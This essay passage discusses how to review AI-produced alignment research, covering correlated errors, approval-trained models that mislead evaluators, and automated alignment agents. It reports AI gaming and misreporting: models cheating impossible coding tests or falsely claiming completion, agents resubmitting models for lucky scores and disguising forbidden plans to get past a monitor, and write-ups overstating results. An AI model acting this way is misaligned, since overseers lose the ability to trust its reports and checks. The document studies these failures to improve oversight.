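The calculation covers only correctness. Mathematicians must also look for earlier versions of each result, credit the right people and write an explanation others can use. They have had little reason to do this for someone else's theorem, since the profession mostly rewards whoever proves a result first. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss changing that. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give credit in hiring and promotion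 for turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. It also says that authors remain responsible for their paper and should understand it in detail, even if software has checked it.

Not all of the 719 remaining manuscripts need all of this work. Reviewers should check every formal statement, because a Lean proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement. Close refereeing should start with the unformalised papers that the most other papers rely on. A full explanation can wait until someone wants to use or teach the result, which may never happen for some papers.

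## Reviewing alignment research, where errors are hard to see

Alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, often has no test as conclusive as a proof checker, which can establish that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. For example, a laboratory may want to know whether its next model would deceive people once it had enough power to get away with it. The direct test is to give the model that power and see what it does, but if it does deceive people, the laboratory may not get a chance to correct the problem and try again.

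Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They put the model in invented scenarios where lying would benefit it, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or deliberately train a small model to deceive and see whether their methods detect the deception. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real model, and no safe experiment can confirm that judgment in advance.

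Other fields have a milder version of the problem. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a new drug on patients gives direct feedback but could kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect on patients. The trade-off is less severe for research that makes AI more capable, because a good idea eventually raises a benchmark score and a bad one mostly wastes computing time. Alignment research may have no feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

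Some alignment research is fairly easy to check. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research tries to improve a number, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion. A lot of the rest resembles ordinary science, where experiments rule out bad ideas. Conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it, is the hardest to check. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual fields include philosophy and futurism, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

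### Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the hardest kind of case a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A task must meet both conditions. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy, since nobody can write down exact criteria, but it doesn't qualify because people are very good at it.

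One hard-to-supervise task is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a new one. Two reviewers could agree on every number in the experiment and still disagree about this. The laboratory must answer many such questions to produce what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own).

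Adding reviewers helps little when their judgment is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and asking more physicists wouldn't have exposed the error. They changed their minds only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The delay did little harm in physics, but a laboratory that wrongly believes its AI model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

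### Why AI's errors may be harder to spot

People make mistakes in alignment research too. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why reviewers may miss a larger share of those made by AI, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything:

- **Selection.** Training on human feedback removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and thereby reveal to the model that it's taking a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.
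- **Arguments people can't evaluate.** A solution for a very capable AI might depend on concepts no person has learned, or on patterns that only show up across vast amounts of data.
- **Correlated outputs.** Agents with the same weights and training data tend to be wrong about the same things, as AI reviewers do.

Nobody has yet tested these claims by comparing how many errors in human and AI alignment research survive the same review. Some of the claims are also stronger than others. Once somebody knows about the file name problem, software can check every file name in seconds. Arguments that people can't evaluate are mostly a concern for future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors of current models are relatively easy to catch. Selection and correlation are more troubling for reviews today, because both can make a review appear to be going well.

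### Ten reports with one flaw

Suppose an agent delivers ten reports on a new model, each concluding that it is safe. Before reading them, the laboratory thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes the tests in a report. An unsafe model passes half the time if the test method works, and always if it doesn't. Any given method has a 10% chance of not working.

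An unsafe model therefore passes the tests in one report with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the ten reports use ten unrelated methods, the chance that it passes them all is

0.55¹⁰ = 0.25%

If all ten use the same method, the chance is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ = 10.1%

Writing *u* for this chance, the probability that a model with only favourable reports is unsafe is *u* / (1 + *u*), which gives:

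| Favourable reports | Risk if the methods are unrelated | Risk if the reports share a method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 9.1% |

A laboratory that mistakes ten reports on one method for ten independent confirmations underestimates the risk by a factor of about 36. Another 90 reports would barely reduce the risk, but halving the chance that the shared method is broken would reduce it from 9.2% to 4.8%. A week spent on the method would therefore be far more useful than the extra reports.

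If ten reports rely on the same method, a reviewer could check every line without finding an error, because each report is correct if the method works. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. The shared assumption is easy to see if each paper states it, but agents and reviewers may never write it down if they all take it for granted. Comparing the papers in pairs can also miss a dependence, since several papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are.

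Such dependence can also appear suddenly. Suppose all ten papers assume that a model can't influence its own training. If this is true of the current model but false of the next, ten good papers will become unreliable at once.

### Training on approval

Developers train language models partly on human ratings, which makes the models more likely to give answers people prefer. If the raters can't tell which answers are right, this training can make a model's work more convincing without making it more correct.

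Here is how selection could work, with invented numbers. An agent's reports contain 200 errors. Half are obvious, such as wrong totals, and reviewers catch 90% of those. The other half are subtle, such as a test that doesn't measure what it is supposed to, and reviewers catch 10%. Developers then train the agent on the reviewers' ratings, which reduces the obvious errors to ten but does not change the number of subtle ones.

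| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reports | 200 | 110 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 100 | 19 |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 91 |

Almost as many errors get through as before, even though reviewers now object about a fifth as often, which could be mistaken for a huge improvement. The reviewers are no less careful, but their detection rate has fallen from 50% to 17%. Testing them with seeded errors based on past corrections would not reveal this drop, because most past corrections were of obvious errors.

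The classic experiments on this are in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After standard training on human preferences, the models convinced people more often but didn't get more answers right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models are now very old, and reviewers with more time might have done better, but the experiments measured approval and correctness separately, which ordinary review can't do.

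Newer models still sometimes present failed work as a success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own 2026 evaluations, which used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. These results don't show that training on human approval was the cause, because coding models also learn from automated tests, which can reward cheating too.

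### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

One way around unreliable human judgment is to choose problems that a benchmark can score. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on agents that worked on ten known failures of this kind, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

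For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

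The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 would get 50%. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark would get zero overall.

The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), with deception at 82%. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods generally also worked in conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

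The agents also beat people, though the contest was uneven. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

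People did most of their checking before the agents started. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark to confirm that the answer key was right and that the benchmark provoked the intended behaviour. This was sensible, but the samples were small. If 25 random examples contain no wrong answers, the error rate could still be as high as 11%, by the same calculation used for samples of a report's claims.

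AI did most of the checking after that, because the agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun. An AI monitor looked for cheating in the agents' records, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the 39 became a reported method, but nobody knows how many cases the monitoring missed, and Claude Opus 4.8 was also the model doing the research.

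Someone who read only that a method passed the test for side effects wouldn't know whether it had weakened the model's general abilities. The test failed methods that clearly damaged those abilities, but it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, although scores for following instructions fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The paper's summary describes the methods as preserving general capability, while the blog version says "largely preserving", which is more accurate.

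Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. This is a good answer to whether a score went up, but it doesn't settle whether a higher score makes a model safer in use. People already faced that fuzzy question when they chose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues largely accept this, describing their benchmarks as proxies and saying the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

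An earlier Anthropic study shows how large that gap can be. Researchers had to use a weak model to train a stronger one without losing too much of the stronger model's ability. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% of the possible performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its production models, the improvement was only half a point and not statistically significant. The newer methods have carried over better to larger models, but a reviewer would still need to see a test on the model the laboratory plans to release.

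### Studies that their expert judges rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no benchmark. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and access to graphics chips for experiments. People who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

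The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and the graders liked their literature reviews, but the research was poor. One paper was about the personas that language models can adopt. The grader found that the agent seemed to have picked the five main traits by hand, and that one of the measures might be circular. The other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble what a model for tables can handle. The agent tried six statistics from inside the model, found no advantage and concluded that no internal signal would help, a conclusion the grader called "a huge leap".

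A reviewer who checks one claim at a time can easily miss that last error, because all six tests in the evidence document may be correct even though they don't support the conclusion. The conclusion needs its own row, with the untried alternatives listed under *what was not done*.

The agents' AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems, including the leap from six statistics. But they listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all roughly equal weight. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. One agent went through about fifteen rounds of its own AI review without an acceptance. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. Still, it suggests an easy improvement to the evidence document, which is to have a reviewer mark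 the objection that would invalidate the conclusion if nobody fixed it.

Kirgis and colleagues say that this kind of grading takes experts days, which is why they could study only two papers. Finding out why the agents had failed took even longer. According to their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), analysing the agents' logs took over a hundred hours.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although Kirgis and colleagues consider both papers unambiguously poor. The graders also had an advantage over ordinary reviewers because they had already spent months on the same question, as Penadés had worked on his before he tried Co-Scientist.

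*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, describes a test with a clearer measure of success. Models tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. They had never seen the human technique. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

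Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it had the human result for comparison. Without that result, a reviewer might have read about a real but small improvement and not known how much better a method could do. For every claimed improvement, it helps to require the name of the strongest known alternative and its score under the same conditions.

However, a reviewer can't discount everything an agent claims. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and one grader complained that heavy hedging obscured the findings. The problem in that study was that the agents gave up on good ideas too early, after small or badly designed tests.

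Running the code also finds errors that reading the paper doesn't. In a 12-week experiment with 936 research agents, running the code and data caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*. Agents whose work was evaluated only on the text often overstated negative findings and overlooked errors in their code. Rerunning the code would help catch a wrong calculation, but rerunning the six statistics would have produced the same six results.

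### Splitting the work into checkable parts

People who can't judge a whole safety assessment may be able to judge its parts. In one approach, a person breaks the question into smaller ones and gives some of them to AI. In another, called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides until the disagreement narrows to a single point that a person can check.

Carlsmith doubts that splitting the work into pieces and having AIs debate each one works for every question. Even with these methods, a large team of crowdworkers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory. But alignment researchers reviewing alignment work would have a smaller gap in expertise, at least while the AI's work is only as good as that of top human experts.

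Combining judgments about individual findings is a separate difficulty. Suppose a conclusion needs four findings, each 90% likely to be right. The probability that all four are right is 66% if they are independent, 90% if they stand or fall together, and 60% if no two can fail at once. A reviewer who has judged each finding perfectly still doesn't know which figure to use. Positive correlation raises the probability here because the conclusion needs every finding, whereas it weakened the evidence from the ten favourable reports.

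The evidence document therefore needs a field for assumptions, so that software can list every claim that depends on a given assumption. It also needs a separate row for each step from results to conclusion, with a probability instead of a plain "accept". Bowkis and colleagues argue that current methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated probabilities. Some of the smaller questions also remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree, so splitting a question helps only if the smaller questions are easier to answer than the original.

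### Judging how the work was made

Carlsmith points out that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A manager reviewing an employee's code may be able to catch honest mistakes but not bugs the employee has hidden. The review is still adequate if the manager has good reason to think the employee wouldn't hide any, but that kind of trust is harder to justify with an AI.

One way to get evidence about work that people can't grade is to study how the AI's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones. If people can grade problems of difficulty one and two but not three, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Good results on the second level are some evidence about how the model will behave on the third. Tools that reveal a model's goals would also help, even if they could only rule out some kinds of deception.

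The evidence document should record the exact model and its instructions, link to the complete log, and give the model's results on similar tasks with known answers. It should also include the plan from before the results came in. The short papers by Anthropic's agents are a good example, because the system locked each one before the agent saw a score, so nobody could adjust the reasoning afterwards.

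The step from level two to level three is still untested. Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can directly measure whether a skill carries over to a task that nobody can grade. For instance, training a model to predict the results of honesty tests is only as useful as the tests themselves. A scheming model could also behave well whenever people can check. Carlsmith accepts that behavioural evidence fails against such a model, so this approach depends on detecting or preventing scheming by other means.

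### Keeping people as judges of less work

A laboratory can also keep people as the final judges and give them less to read. The obvious way is to have an agent pick the most important papers, but people then have to trust its choice.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent reads only these and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The better its predictions, the more of the original information the new studies contain. People would have far less to check and fewer overlapping pieces of evidence to combine.

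However, the score rewards faithfulness to the original papers, which may be wrong. If a hundred papers share a broken method, a perfect condensation will lead the second agent to the same wrong conclusions and still receive the maximum score. The same could happen with fab, the prototype for comparing many agents' reports, if its agents all start from the same few papers. The evidence document should therefore list what the condensation left out and link each new study to its originals, so that people can check a random sample. Someone should also test the most widely shared assumption with a different method.

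Having less research to review gives people more time but doesn't make them better judges. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so a laboratory has to decide whose judgment counts. Choosing and training judges carefully and showing them the important decision points in a study would help, though Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be insufficient. When the judges disagree, the evidence document should record each judge's verdict and reasons instead of an average.

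Bowkis and colleagues propose testing these approaches with an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This applies the seeded error test to whole arguments. It could show that a review process misses too much, but a good result would be less conclusive, since the hidden errors would include only those that the first team and its agent had thought of.
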